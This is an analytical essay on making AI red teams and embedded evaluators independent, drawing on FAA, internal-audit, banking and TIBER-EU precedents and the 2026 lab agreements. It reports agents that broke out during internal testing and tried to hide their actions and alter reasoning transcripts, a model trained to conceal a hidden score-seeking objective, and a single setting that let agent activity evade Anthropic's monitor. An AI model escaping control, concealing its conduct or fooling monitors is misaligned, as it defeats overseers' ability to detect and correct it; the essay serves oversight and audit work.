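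Gioino slightly overstates the case when she writes that both companies have acknowledged the gap. The statements she cites concern particular tests and came before Chan spoke, so they are not replies to his broader claim. They also do not show how often safeguards are missing when employees use a model for everyday work.

Testers often need to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. While the model answers freely, they can still monitor it, block its internet access and stop it if it leaves the test. The more safeguards they remove, the more they need to rely on these outer protections.

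Microsoft's framework covers part of the problem, since testing starts during training and staff repeat the benchmarks at least every six months. For high-risk models, it also requires teams to attack the company's security the way thieves trying to steal the model would. Neither measure shows whether the company could contain a model that misused its own access. The framework lists loss of control as a danger it tracks, but it sets no risk levels for it and says only that Microsoft is researching how to test for it.

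An attack team can test the containment by playing a hostile agent with the same access as a real one. METR (2026), an outside evaluation body, attacked Anthropic's agent monitoring this way. A laboratory's own team should do it regularly. Testers have an obvious deadline before a product launch, but internal use usually expands gradually, as more groups of engineers give an agent more to do. The laboratory could treat each major increase in access as a release and require an attack on the monitoring before, for example, an agent may change the company's main code or use the internet unattended.

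The monitoring relies heavily on AI because the records contain far more than people could read. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for escapes, which would have taken one person about 4,000 working years at a minute each. Yet Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review agents' records "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning.

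An attack team can measure how often a laboratory's monitoring misses misbehaviour by planting examples among ordinary transcripts and counting how many are caught. Some of the examples should include attempts to hide the evidence. If the monitor misses 30 of 100 planted cases, the laboratory knows that a lack of alerts is weak evidence that no misbehaviour occurred. The team should also plant new kinds of misbehaviour from time to time, or engineers may improve the monitor only at finding the kinds the team usually plants.

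## Independence from the people being tested

An attack team that reports a monitor missing 30 of 100 planted cases is criticising its colleagues, and probably the managers who hired it. Independence is the team's freedom from those people. Companies often call a team independent without saying in what respect, which makes the claim hard to check. It becomes easier if one asks who holds each of six powers over the team:

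| Power | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Whether the managers of the product under test can hire, move or fire the testers |
| Pay and budget | Whether bonuses depend on a launch, and who can cut the team's money |
| Choice of targets | Whether the team can test something that nobody asked it to test |
| Access | Who can refuse the team a system, a record or an interview |
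| Receipt of the report | Whether the report goes to someone senior to the people it criticises |
| Publication | Who can delay, shorten or block a public version |

A company can weaken a team without firing anyone, for instance by withholding records or moving people to other departments. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September about reports that the company might have limited the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in their audit of the Hugging Face break-in. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that OpenAI was dividing its Preparedness team's work among existing teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders concerned all reported to its head of safety. Who the testers report to matters more than whether the team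 keeps its name, because if they answer to the managers of the products they test, those managers gain a say over their pay and targets.

### Capture, remoteness and leaks

Members of the Defense Science Board's task force recalled that the red teams they had served on rarely received a clear statement of the objective. A team without one may start guessing what its sponsor wants to hear. The Board considered this a form of capture, which also happens when the surrounding bureaucracy absorbs a team.

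Besides capture and remoteness from decisions, the Board warned that a team can have too little contact with the defenders, who then treat it as just another outside critic. The Board remarked that the Pentagon already had plenty of those and didn't need to pay for more. A team can also leak its findings to outsiders and lose the confidence of decision makers.

Fixing one of these failures can easily cause another. If an organisation gives the team its own building and boss, the team is harder to capture, but it may hear about decisions only after they are made. If the team sits among the engineers, it learns the design and hears about plans early, but its members may come to like the people they are supposed to criticise, or hope for a job on their project. Banning the team from talking to outsiders keeps the engineers' trust but lets managers suppress findings. Managers will find that harder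 if the team has a right to publish, but engineers will then be more careful about what they tell it.

Close contact with engineers threatens a team's independence less than it seems to, because teams lose their independence largely through pressure on careers and money. A team can have access to the engineers every day while someone else sets its pay and decides on dismissals. The Navy ran its submarine programme roughly this way. The team had the details of the submarines but answered to a senior official outside the programme's management, who could order corrections.

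Friendships and career hopes are harder to deal with. The Board expected most red team members to serve only temporarily, which gives them less chance to grow attached to the programme. But temporary members soon need another job in the same organisation, and may not want to annoy a future boss.

The Board's main remedy was "top cover", meaning a charter, a suitable reporting line and support from senior people, sometimes the most senior. It wanted "independence with accountability", meaning that the programmes being challenged should have no authority over the team, but the team should still produce relevant work on time and keep it confidential. Managers should consider the findings seriously and be able to act on them in time, though they need not accept them. The Board also wanted close contact between red and blue teams and unusually careful staff selection. Timing mattered too, because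 a red team can kill a promising idea if it is called in too early and finds problems after the money is spent if it is called in too late.

The Board thought that an organisation's culture might matter more than any of this, and observed that the organisations most in need of red teams often have a culture hostile to them. That is probably true, but an outsider can check a written reporting line more easily than a culture. The duty of confidentiality becomes a problem if the senior official who protects the team ignores a finding, because the team may not tell anyone else.

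### The aviation red team before September 2001

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team in 1990, after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight agents tried to get past security undetected at airports in the United States and abroad. At the time, airlines were responsible for screening passengers and bags under FAA rules, and contractors did much of the work.

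The FAA's local offices also tested the screeners, under rules meant to be fair to the airlines. Inspectors put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its fake bombs among other objects, as a terrorist might.

Bogdan Dzakovic, a former air marshal, joined the team in 1995. In 2003 he testified to the commission investigating the September 11 attacks. His testimony, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), includes these results:

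- In 1996 the team tried to get 31 fake bombs through the checked-baggage system at a large European airport and onto American airliners. All 31 got through.
- In 1998 the team tested passenger checkpoints at several American airports. Where a local office had reported that screeners caught 90% of test objects, the red team's figure was about 10%. At one airport it was about 3%.
- The same year, the team got past the computerised access controls at another large American airport about 85% of the time.

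By the rule of three, 31 failures in a row mean that the screeners' true detection rate was probably below 10%. The checkpoint results are more revealing because they show how much the result depends on how a tester packs the bag, so local offices could report 90% without falsifying anything.

About a month after the attacks, Dzakovic complained to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives disclosures from government employees. He alleged that managers had suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. He said they had told agents not to return to airports with especially bad results. In San Juan in 1998, he said, his manager ordered him to stop testing and to omit from his report an airline employee's remark that they couldn't "do security" when it got so busy. From August 1999, agents were supposed to warn the FAA's local staff before their visits.

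The Department of Transportation's inspector general investigated, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) sent the results to the President that March. The inspector general agreed that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and endangered the public, but found no deliberate suppression. The team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence. Headquarters sent airlines letters of correction based on these reports, but did not routinely show the letters to the red team or to the local offices that were supposed to follow up. It also did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems.

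The dispute over the 31 fake bombs shows how neglect and suppression could look alike from inside the team. Dzakovic said nothing was done. The inspector general found that FAA staff had used X-ray pictures of the test bags to train screeners at Frankfurt airport and had pressed German officials for better security, but nobody had told the red team. The FAA had also expected poor results and wanted them as evidence to persuade Congress to pay for better detection machines.

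The evidence about advance warnings is less clear. Leo Boivin, the team's manager, said he had introduced them for tests of one type of explosives detector because agents kept finding the machines out of order or without a trained operator. Dzakovic said both airports he tested after giving warning had perfect scores, and that results worsened once he stopped. The inspector general replied that two missions were too few to support a conclusion, and that the overall failure rate had risen slightly after the order. But Dzakovic said most agents had stopped giving warnings. If so, many of the later tests were still surprises, and the overall rate cannot show how warnings affected results.

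The inspector general had only conflicting accounts of the San Juan incident. A colleague could not recall the employee's remark, and Boivin denied telling Dzakovic to leave it out. Dzakovic had some reason to distrust the inspector general's office, because he had approached it before the attacks without result. He accused it of omitting his documents and failing to interview many of his witnesses. The Special Counsel put many of his objections to the inspector general, obtained further answers and a new interview with him, and judged the findings reasonable.

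Suppression and neglect had the same effect on aviation security, as the Special Counsel pointed out, but they call for different remedies. If managers hid the findings, somebody else should have controlled the team, and if they failed to follow up, its reports should have gone to someone who had to answer each one. On the inspector general's account, the second remedy would have done more good. The FAA paid the team, so the airlines couldn't fire its members or cut their budget. The team did report terrible results, but it couldn't make anyone at headquarters act on them.

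Before the attacks, Dzakovic had also written to the head of the FAA, in 1998, and later taken his concerns to congressional auditors and the offices of several members of Congress. After the attacks, the government disbanded the red team, and a new agency, the Transportation Security Administration, took over covert testing. Its head, James Loy, kept every former member of the red team out of the new testing unit and presented this as a way to prevent further mismanagement. The Special Counsel objected that the investigation had faulted the managers above the team, not its members. Dzakovic testified that he had spent most of 2002 punching holes in paper and assembling binders for new employees.

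### The case against a team paid by the developer

The FAA at least did not sell airline tickets. An AI developer sells the product that its own team tests, and many critics conclude that outsiders cannot trust such a team. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The developer profits from releasing a model and pays for any delay, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people.
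2. The developer decides who tests the model, what they earn, what they may see and what they may publish.
3. Testers in this position tend to avoid findings that would hold up a release, and those who persist may lose their jobs.
4. Outsiders cannot tell what the testers left out.
5. So when the developer's team reports that a model is safe, outsiders have little reason to rely on it.

Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) make a version of this argument in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. They write that, without binding rules, an AI company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". As evidence, they note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that another incident stayed secret for weeks until outside investigators found it. They help whistleblowers in the AI industry, so they probably see more of its worst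 cases than its ordinary ones.

The claim about profit and delay is broadly right. The claim about control is usually true, but a developer can give up some of its powers. For example, it could let its board choose the head of the red team while still paying the team's salaries.

Dependence can distort results even if every tester is honest. The FAA's local inspectors followed their instructions and reported what they saw, but they had been instructed to run an easy test, out of fairness to the airlines. A laboratory could get the same effect by giving its testers only three days, or by choosing attacks that the model has already learned to refuse. The claim that dependent testers avoid bad news is the easiest to dispute, because many testers care more about finding flaws than about the launch date, and a reputation for finding them helps them get their next job.

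The strongest part of the argument is that the developer usually decides how much to publish about how the team searched and whether it left out anything awkward. Readers need this information to judge a clean result.

The conclusion applies only to reassuring reports, though. When a developer's own team reports a serious flaw, outsiders have more reason than usual to believe it, because the developer had an incentive to keep quiet. The team can also help a developer that sincerely wants to know about flaws. So such a team should not be the public's only protection, but the argument is a poor reason to abolish it.

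### Internal audit and bank model validation

Large companies have long employed people to criticise their managers. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that the most advanced AI developers adopt one such arrangement, internal audit. Internal auditors are employees who assess whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work. They report to the board of directors as well as to managers.

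Schuett uses the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. In an AI company, the first line would be the teams that build and sell the models and manage the risks day to day. The second would be specialists in risk, security or law who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which tells the board how well the other two are doing. A red team would usually fit in the second line. The auditors could then check whether the team had received the access it needed, whether managers had changed its report, and whether anyone had acted on its findings.

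The profession's standards require the board to approve the audit budget and the hiring and removal of the chief auditor. The company still pays the auditors, but the managers they criticise cannot replace the chief auditor without the board's approval.

The arrangement has worked in difficult cases. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, found signs of false accounting. The finance chief, to whom she partly reported, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee instead. WorldCom soon fired the finance chief and announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion in expenses.

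Banks provide a closer comparison because they test mathematical models, such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default. A faulty model can lose a bank a great deal of money. From 2011 to 2026, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for "effective challenge" of models, meaning criticism by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Under the guidance, this depended on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. Generally, the people who validated a model were not supposed to have developed it or to have a stake in its approval. Developers could do some of the testing if someone independent reviewed it.

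The emphasis on influence is useful for AI laboratories because an isolated team with excellent incentives may still have no influence, as the FAA's experience showed. SR 11-7 also envisaged that the staff who controlled a bank's models could restrict their use, which is more power than Microsoft's framework gives its AI red team.

Formal independence did not always protect the banks. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives traded in London in 2012. Its model reviewers worked outside the unit that wanted to use a new risk model, but the bank's own inquiry found that they had apparently hurried their approval under pressure from that unit and may have overlooked flaws as a result.

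The comparison with an AI laboratory fails in several ways. The WorldCom board had a strong interest in learning about false accounts because investors' money was at stake, but an AI company's board may have much less interest in a danger that falls mainly on strangers. A report to the board protects the public only if the directors have a duty to the public, or if someone outside can punish them for ignoring the report. Government supervisors examine the larger banks and can press them to correct weaknesses, while AI companies in the United States have so far mostly made voluntary promises. The commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 include working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Turner and colleagues point out that President Trump called these commitments "morally binding".

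Bank validators also have better evidence than AI auditors, because they can wait a few years and compare a model's forecasts with the loans that went bad. AI auditors should not wait for an attack to learn whether a test correctly measured a model's ability to help with biological weapons. They will therefore have to rely more on whether the company followed a sensible procedure, even though a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still run weak tests.

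Internal auditors often plan their work a year ahead, but an AI company may release several models in that time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) therefore discusses how often to audit, as well as how much technical information auditors need and whether to use employees or outsiders. Employees make it easier to keep secrets, but outsiders depend less on the company. A mixed team seems sensible, as long as the board, not management, chooses the outsiders.

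The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April and is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, the new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents. If so, AI companies can borrow the banks' approach to independence but have no established method to copy for validating a language model.

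Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on individual auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest at a laboratory, because the people best able to judge a new testing method are often the colleagues who invented it.

Reporting to the board also has to be a recognised part of somebody's job. In 2024 Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner. By Aschenbrenner's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sharing a memo about security with the board. He says he was told that the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned again. This is only his side of the story,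 but sending the board such a memo would have been part of an internal auditor's job.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Their work required them to share information with outsiders, and their employer decided afterwards whether they had shared too much or mishandled it. Any attack team may face the same problem, though these three were researchers and investigators more than professional attackers.

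OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not publish the details. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

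Korbak wrote that he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a fuller account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They write that internal policies for the investigation were still "being developed in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he discussed this work with directors and senior executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

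Wang, by contrast, had received access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny being the source of a press report about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing the same information again. METR could probably say a good deal about Korbak's conduct, but it declined to comment to NPR. Documents could settle whether OpenAI's policies were clear, as the company says, or whether the ones for this investigation were still being written, as the researchers say.

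The case supports the claim that a developer controls its testers. OpenAI removed METR's contact without giving the public a specific reason, and the researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. Even if the company was right, an employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it, so her safest course is to tell outside investigators less.

The Defense Science Board's warning about leaks supports the company's side. Engineers will not speak openly to a tester who leaks their secrets, so any workable form of independence must still let the company fire one who does.

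A company could still borrow a rule from internal audit. Before managers could dismiss anyone assigned to work with outside investigators, a board committee would have to review the evidence and hear from the employee. In urgent cases, managers could cut off the employee's access immediately and leave the dismissal to the committee. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board committee for safety and security, but only after they had lost their jobs. An earlier review would have helped OpenAI too, because the public would have had more than the company's word that it acted properly.

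The company should also state in writing what its contact may tell the investigators and who can quickly settle unclear cases. Korbak and colleagues asked for such rules, and an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations in an internal memo quoted by NPR. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. It had not done so by mid-November, when OpenAI named METR among its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

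### What SB 53 gives employees who assess risk

In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for protection against retaliation. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. California addressed part of this complaint in SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026.

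SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. A red-team member who tests for such dangers would probably qualify. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's safety and transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

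The employee can report to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, to a manager with authority over her, or to another protected employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish her for reporting or use a contract or company policy to prevent it. If she sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating and, if she wins, to pay her legal fees.

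Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company. They have to update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and inform their officers and directors at least every quarter. This lets a tester bring a concern to the board without going through her own managers, even at a company without internal auditors.

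The law would be of limited use in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. METR is neither a government authority nor an employee of the company, so telling METR something is not a protected report. Korbak also describes those conversations as part of his normal work. He and his colleagues would have a better case if they could show that they had warned a manager about a catastrophic danger and that the warning contributed to their dismissal, but they do not say so in their letter.

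Most of what an AI red team finds also falls well below SB 53's threshold. A chatbot that helps one fraudster or answers a grieving customer badly does not threaten 50 lives. Other California rules protect employees who report lawbreaking to the government or to their managers, but a harmful answer from a chatbot may not break any law. Outside contractors do much of the testing at some companies, but they are not the developer's employees, so SB 53 would generally not protect them. For contractors, and for employees whose findings fall below the threshold, protection depends largely on what the developer has promised in its contracts and policies.

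## Inside and outside testers

An outside tester can report bad news about a company without risking a job there, and she may notice faults that its employees have learned to live with. But she sees only what the company shows her. The company's own team can start earlier, talk to the engineers more easily, and test again after every change.

An outside tester can be less independent than an inside one. A security firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on its client, while an employee who answers to the board may have much less reason to.

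### The DIAOLS test

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried both inside and outside testers on the same system. In 1969 it was running an information system, later called DIAOLS, that encrypted its data and checked each user's right to see it. The agency developed an expanded version and hoped to use it to store material at several levels of secrecy, as the Air Force hoped to do with Multics.

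The DIA tested the system extensively in-house, and it let teams from the wider intelligence community test it from July 1971 to August 1972. A history quoted by Van Vleck calls the result "a disaster" for the DIA. The attackers penetrated the operating system so thoroughly that they controlled it from a distant terminal. The agency never got the system certified for use at several levels of secrecy.

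The outsiders may have succeeded because they were better at breaking in, rather than because they were independent. In-house testers also often check that a system does what its users need instead of looking for ways to abuse it. Whatever the reason, outsiders could still take over the DIA's system after long in-house testing. The agency deserves some credit for letting them try before it relied on the system.

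### Threat-led tests in finance

Financial regulators have probably gone furthest in writing down how insiders and outsiders should share a test. The Bank of England introduced a scheme called CBEST in 2014, under which accredited firms attack a bank. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. These tests are "threat-led", meaning that the attackers copy criminals or foreign states thought to threaten that particular bank, as an aggressor squadron copies a known air force.

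The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for the financial institutions that regulators select. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), these institutions must hold a test at least every three years, though the ECB can change the interval for the banks it supervises. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the technical standard under the Act, lays down the steps:

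1. The public authority in charge tells the bank that a test is due. Within three months the bank appoints someone to lead the test, gives it a code name and states whether it wants to use its own testers. Within six months it submits a list of the critical functions to attack, which both its management body and the authority must approve.
2. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack this bank and how, usually for about four weeks. The bank's test leader chooses at least three scenarios. At most one may depart from known threats and anticipate a future one.
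3. The testers write a plan. Once the bank's test leaders and the authority have approved it, they attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks and report their progress every week. The bank's defenders don't know that a test is under way.
4. After the attack, the bank tells its defenders. The testers report within four weeks. Within ten weeks the defenders write their own account, and the two sides replay the attack together.
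5. When the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for repairs. If the test met the rules, the authority issues an attestation.

The bank chooses and pays the testers, and a small control team of its own staff runs the test. This resembles an AI company hiring its own assessors, except that the bank cannot hire testers whom the authority considers unqualified, and it needs the authority's approval for the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work.

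The authority also appoints a test manager, who follows the test but does not run it and is not accountable for its results. The manager acts as an outside referee, while the control team does the white team's daily work. If the bank breaks the rules and does not correct the problem, the ECB can end the test and require another. The Commission encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test, partly so that the bank treats the test as a chance to learn.

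To make up for the outsiders' lack of knowledge, the standard lets the control team give them a "leg-up", such as a piece of information or access to an internal network, when they get stuck and have no other reasonable way forward. A foreign intelligence service might spend a year getting past a barrier that stops a hired team for its whole 12 weeks. With a leg-up, the team can find out what lies behind the barrier. The result then shows what an intruder could do once inside, but is weak evidence of how easily she would get there.

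### When a bank may use its own testers

TIBER-EU originally allowed only external testers. As Better Regulation's *Approach on the use of internal testers* (2023) records, EU legislators departed from this to let institutions use the skills they already had on their staff. They attached conditions, most of which appear in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* and Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*, which reproduce the Act:

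- A public authority must approve the use of internal testers.
- The authority must verify that the institution has enough dedicated resources, and must ensure that it avoids conflicts of interest while designing and carrying out the test.
- The intelligence firm must always come from outside.
- An institution that uses internal testers must hire external ones every three tests.
- Banks that the EU classes as significant, which the ECB supervises, may use only external testers.

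The Commission's standard also requires the institution to have a written policy, reviewed periodically, for training its testers and judging their suitability, competence and possible conflicts of interest. The team must have a leader and at least two other members. All of them must have worked for the institution, or for a technology provider in the same group, for the previous 12 months. The institution must make sure that lending them to the test does not weaken its defences. It must also mention their use in its first submission to the authority, in the red team's report and in the final summary.

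Under the standard, a team with both insiders and outsiders counts as internal. Otherwise, an institution could add one consultant to its own team and call the test external.

The EU's rules are still fairly generous to smaller institutions. One that tests every three years and uses its own staff whenever it can would face an external team about once in nine years. An AI laboratory could replace its models many times in that period, so it would need a rule tied to major models or to increases in what its agents may do. The EU's ban on self-testing by the largest banks is a better precedent. These banks can probably afford the best internal testers, but their failure would hurt the most people outside the bank.

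### What access adds

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of what testers lose without access. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model. Developers often train a language model with a second model that scores its answers. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about quirks in such scoring, for example that the scorer overrated recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the quirks. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

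The three successful teams searched the training data, attacked the model with prompts, and used tools that identify concepts inside it. The team that failed could only send requests to the model, which was roughly the access outside evaluators usually had at the time.

Four teams are too few to prove much. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. A stronger reason to think access mattered is that the invented documents described the quirks, so a team that could search the training data had a good chance of finding those descriptions. The training data might not describe an accidental flaw, so access to it may help less in a real case.

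Evaluators have since found a real weakness that they would probably have missed from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR later reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found gaps.

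Outsiders had already been testing AI models for years. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Those tests covered dangerous abilities and deception, among other things, and outside teams could use their own methods. But the tests did not assess how well the company controlled the model when its own staff used it.

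Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to be hired to do embedded evaluations, so it had an interest in making this argument. But it is right about the timing, since OpenAI's models broke out during internal testing.

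On-site access is not enough either. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate that break-in, but Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

### The 2026 agreements, clause by clause

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. An evaluator who works inside a laboratory with this kind of access is called an embedded assessor.

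Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the arrangement with METR had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR employees equipment and a workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo's terms appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

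| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | The risks of Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed models, records and staff | A few models and selected tests and transcripts |
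| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow cuts | OpenAI can request cuts of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request cuts of non-public information |
| Explaining limits | METR can disclose cuts and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions | Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused |

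OpenAI agreed on a separate subject with each assessor. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run but cannot simply move to another. The two have also tentatively agreed on a second test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

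A narrow subject is a reasonable starting point for six people with four months. But the company knows where its weak points are and could steer assessors away from them. In a bank's test, the authority would have to approve the scope. Transluce's right to publish OpenAI's refusals is a weaker safeguard, but it would at least reveal a suspicious pattern.

METR took no money from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce is also working without payment, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and office space. Working unpaid removes the most obvious reason for an evaluator to please the company. But each still depends on the company it evaluates for access, and may not be invited back if it annoys that company.

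Goodfire's researchers study what happens inside a model during training, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for their findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an outside check the way it counts the others.

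OpenAI must approve Transluce employees before they can work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to be able to keep out people who might steal from it or who have ties to a competitor. But it could use the same power to exclude a persistent critic, so an assessor should be able to publish that the company rejected someone.

OpenAI can ask assessors to postpone publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September included time to fix findings before they became public. Karger and Schell also gave Honeywell time to fix flaws before making them public. A delay of a few weeks may protect users from anyone who would exploit the flaw, but one that lasts until the model has been on sale for months mainly protects the company.

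Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. This is a serious restriction, because embedded assessors are most useful for examining models that outsiders cannot reach. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. The effect of the unpublished findings will therefore depend largely on whether the directors act on them.

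Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. The rule guards against publishing rumors as fact, but an employee's account may be the only evidence of a hidden problem.

### METR's redacted report

In the first large test of the Anthropic terms, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

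METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

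Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be very useful to its competitors. Readers are much better off with the notice than without it, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. This matters particularly because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read the evidence differently, and no outside expert can check METR's reading of it.

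Redaction had mattered less a few months earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The comparison suggests that redaction becomes a bigger problem as evaluators get closer to commercially valuable secrets. It does not show that Anthropic became more secretive, because the two reports covered different subjects.

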